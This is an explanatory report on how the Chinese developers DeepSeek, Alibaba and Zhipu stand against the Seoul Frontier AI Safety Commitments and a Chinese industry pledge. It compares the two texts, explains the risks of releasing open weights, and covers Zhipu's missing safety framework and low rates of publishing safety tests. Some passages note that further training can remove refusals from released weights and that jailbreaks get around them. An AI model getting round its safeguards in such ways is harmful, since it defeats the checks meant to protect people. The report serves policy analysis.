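# DeepSeek, Alibaba Qwen and Zhipu under Chinese and international AI safety pledges

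## The three companies, open weights and the pledges of 2024

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are Chinese companies that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. All three have published models that anyone can download. Of the three, only Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul pledges) at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That December, all three companies and fourteen other Chinese firms signed the AI Safety Commitments of a Chinese industry alliance (the Chinese pledges). Both sets of pledges are voluntary and mainly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones, or more so.

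It is hard to establish in any country whether such promises change what a company releases. It is harder in China because the government has its own procedures for AI services and is involved in the alliance that collected the signatures.

### The companies

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). The Hangzhou company was little known abroad until January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in written steps before answering. R1 was cheap and good enough to frighten investors, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) credits it with the chipmaker Nvidia's one-day fall in value, the largest in US stock market history.

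DeepSeek sells access to its models, but its founder, Liang, and his investors have paid for its growth. It completed its first financing round only in June 2026, at a valuation above $50 billion. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) lists Liang, the internet group Tencent and entities tied to the battery maker CATL among the reported backers. Liang kept control by leading that round, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek raised about $15 billion in a second round in October, according to Gonzalez's *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gives a slightly higher figure and includes some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion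 ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that a Shanghai listing may follow in early 2027. For now, Liang can probably still decide what DeepSeek gives away.

Alibaba, by contrast, is a publicly traded e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Its Qwen team is one part of a large business that can earn money from AI by selling computing and software around it. Its flagship model since 16 November 2026 has been Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Alibaba has not released those parameters, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, and charges developers $1.50 per million tokens of input and $4.50 per million of output (a token is a word or part of one). Smaller Qwen models remain downloadable, including Qwen3.8-Flash, which Alibaba released in August (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective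 Qwen AI Model*, 2026).

Zhipu now does business as Z.ai, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). Its models are called GLM, and it released GLM-5, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and a cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash in quick succession.

Zhipu is a listed company, so its accounts are public. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (Li, 2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan for the first half of 2026, about five times the figure a year earlier. Some 86.5% of it, up from 15.2% in the first half of 2025, came from the company's open platform and its API, the interface through which customers' software calls a model on Zhipu's servers. Zhipu's older business of installing models on customers' own machines shrank by more than half. The company still lost 2.07 billion yuan in the half-year and spent more than twice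 its revenue on research.

That shift affects release decisions, because a company that charges per call wants customers on its own servers, and downloadable weights let them run the model elsewhere. Releasing weights also advertises the company and attracts developers who may later pay. Stanford HAI considers the long-term viability of such strategies uncertain.

The three companies are rivals, but they have financial ties. Alibaba companies and Tencent have backed Zhipu (MLex, 2025), and Tencent is also an investor in DeepSeek.

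### Open weights and hosted services

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A company can offer the model as a hosted service, keeping the file on its own computers and letting people use it through a website, an app or an API. It can also release the model with open weights, posting the file for anyone to download, run and alter. Many companies do both with the same model.

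Suppose someone discovers three months after release that a model reliably helps with a dangerous step in making a pathogen. If the model is only hosted, its developer can search its logs, if it keeps them, for people who asked about that step and close their accounts. It can add a filter the same afternoon, retrain the model over the following weeks and swap in the new version without users doing anything. If none of that works, it can switch the model off.

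Releasing a model's weights is, for practical purposes, permanent. The developer has no logs, because questions put to other people's copies never reach its servers, and it has no list of who holds a copy. It can post a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the people who most want dangerous answers are the least likely to. It can delete the file from its own page, but copies will remain on other sites, on the servers of companies that rent the model out, and on private disks. The law offers little help. DeepSeek releases its weights mostly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the material as long as the copyright notice stays attached. A stricter licence would only let the company sue people who broke its terms.

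Some safety measures are built into a model's weights, while others run outside the model. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the released weights include that training. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a modest amount of further training can weaken or remove the refusals. The measures outside the model, called guardrails, are filters and monitors that a company runs around a hosted service, such as a second program that reads each question and blocks suspicious ones. Guardrails stay on the company's servers when it releases the weights. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's December 2026 policy treats hosted services and open weights as separate channels for this reason.

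Hosting a model doesn't guarantee safety. Filters can miss things, thieves can steal the weights, and switching a model off doesn't undo harm already done with it. Open weights also have real benefits, because outside researchers can inspect the full model and users can keep their data on their own machines. But a developer that publishes weights loses the chance to correct mistakes later, so it has to find the serious problems before release, by testing the model without guardrails. Keeping a safety promise is therefore most demanding for a company like DeepSeek just before a release.

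### Why rivals promise each other anything

Testing takes time, and holding back a model costs money. A developer that does either alone may lose customers to a competitor that did neither. If all the serious competitors promise the same precautions, each can be careful without falling behind, because the others accept the same delays and expense. This argument depends on all of them taking part. One capable company outside the arrangement can take the customers that the others gave up, which gives the signatories a reason to loosen their own rules. Open weights make this worse, because an outsider that publishes a dangerous model makes the capability available to everyone, including people whom the careful companies turned away. The others' restraint then adds rather little safety. An outsider whose models are well behind does much less damage.

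Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, applied this reasoning to Seoul. He considered the near-absence of Chinese firms a substantial limitation because it left out most developers from one of the two countries that matter most. He added that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and that those that stayed away were not necessarily uninterested.

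Companies also have less strategic reasons to sign. The preamble to the Chinese pledges describes self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community", a sensible aim for firms that want foreign users. Both sets of pledges are public declarations that companies make alongside their rivals, not contracts, and no signatory can sue another for breaking one. Such pledges can at most directly make a broken promise visible.

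### Who signed what

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. Nvidia, the California start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI were added to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists that February date as its last update, so neither company appears to have joined since.

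Some companies on the Chinese list are hard to recognize because it uses legal names, a few of which the usual English version translates literally. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists Zhipu as "Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology", DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". All four signed, as did Alibaba. The other twelve signatories include Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and two state-owned telecoms groups. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only companies on both lists.

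| Date | Pledge or statement | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu | Other Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul pledges, first 16 companies | No | No | Signed | None |
| December 2024 | Chinese pledges, first 17 companies | Signed | Signed | Signed | 14, including MiniMax and 01.AI |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul pledges, 4 companies added | No | No | Already on the list | MiniMax, 01.AI |
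| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement, signed by individuals | Nobody | Nobody from Alibaba Cloud | Chief executive | Not covered here |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Not known to have signed | Not known to have signed | Not known to have signed | None known |

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is on neither the Seoul list nor the first Chinese one. Its models are competitive. In test results that Stan cites, Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on a benchmark of computer tasks, compared with 48.5 for Alibaba's new flagship. If one abstaining company can weaken a set of promises, Moonshot is a more obvious candidate than DeepSeek or Alibaba, which at least signed the Chinese pledge.

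The October 2025 Superintelligence Statement called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed it. Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Zhang was the only corporate leader among them to sign. He signed in a personal capacity, so his signature does not commit Zhipu to anything.

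The New Delhi commitments came out of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Fortune (2026) described them as voluntary agreements between Indian companies and global frontier developers. Chinese attendance was thin, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), and no Chinese signatory is known. Signing would have done little about severe risks anyway, because the commitments cover studying how people use AI and testing models in more languages, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

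### The alliance behind the Chinese pledges

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) gathered the Chinese signatures. It is formally a consortium of companies, but a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs it. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance. CAICT is the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, as Wang (2025) notes in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*. The two are so closely tied that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the alliance a part of CAICT.

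CAICT has stayed involved since the signing. In July 2025 Yu led the launch of an expanded framework built on the 2024 pledges, and CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

Singer thinks this backing gives the Chinese pledges particular weight, and he cites a precedent. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. He says this work became the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably read the 2024 pledges as a preview of regulation, and might hesitate to ignore a promise collected by its own ministry's think tank. Britain and South Korea, which organised the Seoul pledges, have no comparable power over Zhipu.

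This argument relies on institutional ties, though, so it is limited evidence. The Chinese text describes the pledges as self-regulation and sets no penalty for breaking them. The ministry's influence could also discourage caution, since the government wants AI to strengthen the economy. Singer suspects this is one reason the Chinese text places less emphasis than the Seoul text on red lines, the levels of danger a model must not reach.

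## What the Seoul and Chinese pledges require

Both texts are short, and most of what they require is ordinary good management that one competent safety department could handle. The Seoul pledges consist of a preamble, a list of best practices and eight numbered paragraphs. The Chinese pledges are six commitments on safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research. The companies that signed in Seoul also promised to stop if they could not make a model safe enough, a promise the Chinese text does not seem to contain.

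### How the Seoul promise to stop works

The text that the UK government published commits signatories to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. A threshold may refer to what a model can do, to an estimate of risk, to the safeguards in place or to the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can check whether the model has crossed it. The pledges contain no thresholds of their own. As a hypothetical example, a company might decide that none of its models may enable a biology undergraduate to complete a step in making a weapon that the student could not complete with only textbooks and a search engine. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government (China's, in Zhipu's case) where appropriate. It should also explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

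Signatories also commit to assessing risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, and to monitoring how close a model is to the threshold. The early checks matter because a company that tests only the finished model has already paid for it and has a strong incentive to sell it. The assessment should cover foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate", which gives companies considerable room to leave them out.

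If the model crosses the threshold, the company tries to reduce the risk, for example by changing how the model behaves or tightening security around the unreleased weights. The threshold applies to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures, so a dangerous ability does not by itself end the project. A model with dangerous knowledge of chemistry, for example, might still be acceptable with a good filter.

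If the measures fail, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because the promise covers development, in an extreme case a company would have to abandon a model halfway through training. The clause is prominent in the UK government's press release announcing the pledges, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In it, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomes the clause as a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe.

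The obvious weakness is that the company itself picks the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It could set thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them, or it could raise them later, provided that it published the change and its reasons. The main protection is that outsiders can read published thresholds and object to them.

### The two texts compared

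The table compares the Seoul pledges with the Chinese pledges as companies first signed them. In red-teaming, experts test a model by acting as hostile users and trying to get harmful behaviour out of it.

| Subject | Seoul pledges (May 2024) | Chinese pledges (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models generally, with extra attention to large ones |
| Risk assessment | Across the life cycle, including before deployment; covers foreseeable misuse | Risk management across development and deployment; types of risk left open |
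| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before release or update; for large models, priority to general abilities and to fields such as healthcare and finance |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Company sets them, explains them and gives examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
| Promise not to develop or deploy | Yes, if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
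| Security of weights | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights | No mention of weights; encryption of operational data and penetration tests of infrastructure |
| Open release | No mention | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Transparency | Published safety framework, plus capabilities, limitations and progress on the pledges | Safety governance measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks |
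| Internal governance | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Outside scrutiny | Account of how, if at all, outsiders take part; fuller information for home governments | General "oversight of all stakeholders" |
| Deadline | Safety framework by the French summit of February 2025 | None |
| Enforcement | None | None |

The Chinese text requires a designated person in charge of safety, which is easy to check from inside a company and hard to fake. Signatories also promise to look for data poisoning, where someone corrupts a model's training data, and to keep an emergency procedure for security incidents. The Seoul text has nothing as specific on either. These duties are sensible, but a company can carry out all of them and still publish a dangerous model.

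The nearest Chinese equivalent to a threshold is the phrase about "risk baselines". Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reproduces the Chinese wording from the July 2025 version, in which companies set baselines that fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求). This sounds more like a business requirement than a limit on danger. In information security, a baseline is also usually the minimum protection that every system must have, whereas a Seoul threshold is a maximum amount of risk.

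Even if "baseline" is read generously, as a line that models must not cross, the Chinese text sets no consequence for crossing it. Signatories must outline their "processes and measures for risk identification and mitigation", which may include a rule against release but don't have to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, describes the Seoul pledges as placing "greater emphasis" on critical thresholds. This understates the difference, because the Seoul pledges contain a duty that the Chinese text lacks.

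### What either text requires for open weights

The Seoul pledges do not mention open release. They mention weights twice, both times about protecting unreleased ones, so that duty ends once a company publishes them. The pledges also do not define "deploy", but excluding the publication of weights would be odd. Signatories have to consider the context of deployment and how well their safeguards work, and publishing weights affects safeguards more than any other context because people can download the model without the guardrails. On that reading, a company may publish weights if and only if the risk without guardrails stays below its thresholds.

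The signatories evidently thought they could keep releasing open models. In the UK government's press release, Meta's Nick Clegg praised his company's open model Llama 3. Najwa Aaraj, head of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, said her institute was committed to open-sourcing its models.

The Chinese pledges cover open release in half a sentence. In the English version issued by the China AI Industry Alliance, signatories will "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Chinese wording in the 2025 version (开源时采取相应的安全措施) is slightly more specific, since it calls for corresponding safety measures *when* open-sourcing something. The clause addresses a problem that the Seoul text omits, but it is worded as if the release will go ahead, and it leaves the company to decide what is "appropriate", which might be anything from a warning in the model's documentation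 to six months of testing.

### Whether a company behind the leaders has a way out

The Seoul pledges apply only to frontier models, defined as versatile, highly capable models whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Based on the wording alone, a company some months behind the leaders could plausibly argue that its models do not match the most advanced ones, so the pledges do not cover them.

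Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a company that did not sign in Seoul, shows how hard the definition is to apply. Within a day of its release in July 2026, it displaced Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable 5, at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, wrote that the model looked "almost as good" as the best from Anthropic or OpenAI. The definition gives no way to decide whether a model qualifies if it matches the leaders at one task but only almost matches them overall.

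Three things count against the excuse that a company's models are too far behind the best to be covered. Samsung, IBM and Naver signed in Seoul alongside OpenAI and Google, and many of the signatures would have been pointless if only the makers of the very best models had duties. The UK government also announced that the companies would "each publish safety frameworks", with no exception for those further behind. Finally, a company has to test its model to know how it compares, which means starting the assessment it hoped to avoid.

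The more serious objection is that a model's danger does not depend on its rank. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so after a rival releases a better one. But the definition covers only the "most advanced" models, so that model can drop out of the pledges as the leaders pull ahead. This is a particular problem for open weights. A leader might offer a dangerous ability only behind filters and account checks, and half a year later a follower could publish weights with the same ability and no filters.

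Unlike the Seoul pledges, the Chinese pledges cover AI models in general, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could not avoid them by arguing that its model was not at the frontier. Zhipu signed both, so if it used the frontier definition to avoid its Seoul commitments, its Chinese ones would still apply.

### The July 2025 revision

CAICT, the government think tank behind the Chinese pledges, presented an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state think tank. They presented it under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

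According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five commitments stayed the same, the sixth changed and a seventh was added. The revised sixth commits companies to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to guard against abuse in "high-risk scenarios", but the framework does not specify these fields or scenarios. The seventh commits companies to take part in international dialogue on AI safety, share their experience of managing risk and help teach the public about AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, was more specific about misuse at the same session, warning that people could use advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

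The 2025 revision also removed a pledge to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in embodied AI, such as robots. This pledge, part of the sixth commitment in 2024, was the closest the Chinese pledges came to addressing loss of human control over AI, and the 2025 text has no equivalent. The removal may only have been meant to tidy the wording. Concordia AI judges that the new version puts slightly more focus on frontier safety overall, which seems right for misuse, a topic the revision added, but rather generous for the rest.

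It is less clear who has signed the new version. A website launched by CAICT and the industry alliance listed the original 17 companies and five more: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms supplier ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of large language models. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. An unnamed reader objected in a comment on the article that there had been no second round, only a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed.

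An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but CAICT's own announcement is fairly consistent with it. CAICT said that research bodies were launching the framework and promised to work with "the signing companies" afterwards, but it did not list any companies that had signed the new text. Until such a list appears, DeepSeek's absence should not count as a refusal, and it is safer to treat the three companies as bound by the 2024 wording.

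CAICT followed up on the original pledges by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and recommended OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples. In these documents, the two American companies tie precautions to dangerous capabilities. The organisers had not required signatories to adopt a threshold policy of this kind. By July the website carried short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found relatively generic and not very informative about what any single company did.

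### Who would notice a broken promise

Neither text sets up an inspector or a penalty. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The question was reasonable because four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to let outsiders test their systems before release, and Politico had reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Bengio praised the Seoul pledges but expected that regulation would have to accompany them.

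The Seoul deadline partly makes up for this. Each original signatory pledged to publish a document by February 2025, so anyone can check whether it exists, whether it contains thresholds, and how it compares with the eight paragraphs. The Chinese pledges set no deadline for a public document, and the information CAICT requested in March went to CAICT. But CAICT has a ministry behind it and can keep asking, whereas the Seoul text gives no organisation the job of following up. Still, a company could report truthfully to CAICT on its team and its tests, and satisfy every Chinese commitment, without ever considering whether there was any model it would refuse to release.

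### Do the two sets of pledges converge?

In January 2025, Singer compared the Chinese pledges with the Seoul ones and found similar, sometimes identical, wording on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams. Both sets also promised to fund research and to use AI on global problems. He took this as good reason to believe that the Seoul pledges had directly inspired the Chinese ones. He also noted that China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. In 2023, for instance, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. On this view, the December pledges might be a step towards more Chinese companies signing the Seoul pledges in time for the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI then signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

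The table supports much of this. The rows on internal governance and transparency are close, and both texts call for testing before release. The red-teaming commitments match less closely than Singer suggests. He says both sets of companies promise exercises to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul text ties red-teaming to severe threats. The Chinese signatories promise to test for performance, safety and reliability, with priority to areas such as education, finance and law. A company could complete this testing and learn whether its model gives bad legal advice without ever testing it on questions about pathogens.

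Singer concedes that the largest difference is that the Seoul pledges are "fundamentally focused" on red lines and on what companies do when a model reaches them. This difference weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. He adds the sixteen new Chinese signatories to the sixteen from Seoul and observes that most makers of powerful models have now signed at least one set of pledges. That combined count is meaningful for the pledges on safety teams and disclosure, but Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only companies on the Chinese list that also made the promise to stop, which leaves fourteen that did not.

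Alex Colville gives another argument against the convergence reading in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He argues that "safety" means something different in the Chinese pledges, because official Chinese standards for generative AI list threats to the political order first among 31 risks. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to those standards. He thinks the companies probably understood their pledge the same way, with political security first.

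Colville is inferring the meaning of one document from another that a different body issued. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, released the standards, while the pledges came from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. The pledges don't mention political content, and CAICT's recommendation of the OpenAI and Anthropic policies suggests that its staff had other dangers in mind as well. Still, Colville has found a real loophole. Because the Chinese text doesn't specify which risks red-teaming must cover, a company could point to tests for forbidden political answers and say it had kept its promise. The Seoul signatories would find that harder, since they promised to look for severe threats.

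The Seoul and Chinese pledges have converged on how companies organise and describe their safety work. In 2024 they had little in common on whether a company must ever withhold a model, and the 2025 revision did little to change that.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company is about to publish a new model's weights. Its testers find that the model can help a person with modest laboratory training complete a step in growing a dangerous pathogen, using advice that the person could not have found elsewhere.

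If the company is Zhipu and the model counts as a frontier model, the Seoul pledges apply, and Zhipu should already have a published framework with thresholds for severe risks. The pledges do not list those risks or mention biological weapons. In a separate statement at the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). China was not one of them (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). Under the Seoul pledges, though, a company's thresholds should align with international agreements to which its home government is a party. China is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, so a framework that left out biological risks would be very hard to defend.

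If Zhipu has a biological threshold and the model crosses it, Zhipu has to try to reduce the risk. It has to judge the result on the model as people will receive it, without filters and with refusals that users can remove. Zhipu might retrain the model without the most dangerous material, then have its testers try to put the knowledge back. If they fail, and the remaining risk is below the threshold, Zhipu may publish the model.

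Under the Seoul pledge, a developer may not publish a model's weights if doing so would push the risk above its threshold. It could still sell access through its own service if filters and monitoring kept the risk below the threshold. If they could not, it would have to withhold the model and stop developing it. In every case, it must explain publicly how it applied its safety framework, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and it should share more with trusted parties such as its home government.

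DeepSeek and Alibaba have made only the Chinese pledges. They must have someone in charge of safety and a team to assess risks, and they must red-team the model before release. The pledges do not specifically require testing for biological risks, so a company could keep this promise and still miss the problem. If its testers do find the problem, the company must follow its own procedure for reducing risks, take "appropriate" measures for the open release, and disclose potential risks in the model's documentation or terms of service. It could then release the weights. A conscientious company might decide that withholding them was the only appropriate measure, but that would be its own judgement, and a competitor with the same model and pledge could decide the opposite.

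If the 2025 wording applied, it would strengthen the case for withholding model weights. Companies would have to "prevent potential risks" of abuse in high-risk scenarios, and it is difficult to see how they could prevent abuse of published weights that anyone can copy and alter. But the Chinese verb, 防范, means to guard against something, which is milder than "prevent" because a company can guard against abuse without stopping it. A company that wanted to publish its weights could add a licence term forbidding weapons work and cite that as its precaution.

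## What the companies have published about safety

Outsiders can't observe a company's safety tests, so most of the evidence about whether it keeps its promises comes from documents it publishes. If a company promised to run tests and has published nothing about them, it is hard to tell whether it kept the promise, because it may have tested thoroughly without telling anyone. A missing document is much clearer evidence when the company promised to publish it. Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set out its rules for measuring severe risks and for deciding when not to build or release a model.

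### Zhipu's missing framework

Zhipu missed the deadline for Seoul signatories to publish a safety framework. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of these frameworks. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named Zhipu among six signatories that had not published one, and METR still named the same six in December 2025.

In November 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. That wording matches a multiple-choice answer in a questionnaire the institute had sent to companies earlier that year. The entry therefore probably repeats Zhipu's own answer, which may have referred to an internal document.

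Later evidence supports METR's finding. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Zhipu as having no public safety framework and recommends that it publish one. The index would not include a framework published after that date, but any such framework would be at least fifteen months late.

In its 2025 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) controllable and safe. Zhipu replied that it had an internal plan, but that its models had not reached that level, "so we prefer not to release the related plans".

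This is a fair reason for keeping an AGI plan private but a poor one for not publishing a Seoul framework, because the Seoul pledges concern today's most advanced models and don't mention AGI. A threshold is also useful only if the company writes it down before a model reaches it.

Zhipu's own warnings make it harder still to argue that its models are too weak to need a framework. In August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company with a framework would do roughly the same, but Zhipu had published no threshold, so outsiders could not tell what test result, if any, would have made it hold the weights back for longer.

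### How the other signatories compare

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul or joined later had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and the Emirati company G42. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published no framework: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the French developer Mistral, the American start-up Inflection AI, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

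All three Chinese signatories lacked a framework, as did three of the other seventeen. Three companies are too few to prove much about China, but the same gap appears among the four companies that joined in February 2025. Nvidia and Magic had frameworks on the list by March, while MiniMax and 01.AI still had none in December.

Most of the laggards share a nationality, but five of the six, all except Inflection, are also known for releasing open weights. A framework is more awkward for such a company because it has to assess its model without guardrails and may find that it cannot release the weights. Like Zhipu, Mistral releases open weights and still had no framework in June 2026. But Meta and Nvidia have also released many open models, and both have written frameworks.

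Nothing in China seems to prevent a developer from publishing a safety framework. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a detailed one with Concordia AI. The essay does not count the laboratory as a frontier developer, so it may have had less to lose by writing down limits than Zhipu would.

Other companies' published frameworks give some idea of what Zhipu has left out. In the versions that the Future of Life Institute compared, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For malicious use, xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta sorts its models into three levels of risk. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and can be "critical"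 if merely continuing to develop it could do so.

Readers can argue with these definitions, but many of the documents are still weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what the twelve frameworks commit each company to do. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that few of the thresholds they read were quantitative. They also found that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

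Some of the companies that met the deadline have since retreated from their most demanding commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Anthropic, for example, replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

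This matters for judging Zhipu because the promise to stop was central to the Seoul pledges, and the document was mainly a way to make that promise checkable. Zhipu failed to produce the document, while the leading American companies produced it and then loosened the promise. It isn't obvious which is worse for safety, but critics could catch the American companies retreating by comparing the old text with the new. If Zhipu has changed its internal limits since 2024, or never had any, nobody outside the company would know.

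DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they did not break a promise by lacking a safety framework in June 2026. The DeepSeek risk-management policy that Liu reported on came in December 2026.

### How often Chinese developers publish test results

The Chinese pledges do not require a framework, but all three companies promised under them to test their models and disclose capabilities, limitations and potential risks. The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm that looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists the nine as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

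According to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted only concrete safety results for a particular model, such as those on harmful answers, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It did not count general statements that a model had gone through safety training or evaluation.

On that definition, 31 of the 857 releases (3.6%) had a safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For the other 13, the company presumably published something about safety that SemiAnalysis could not tie to that exact model.

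Results for another 16 models came out after launch, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026). The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. By then, it is too late to recall weights that people have already downloaded.

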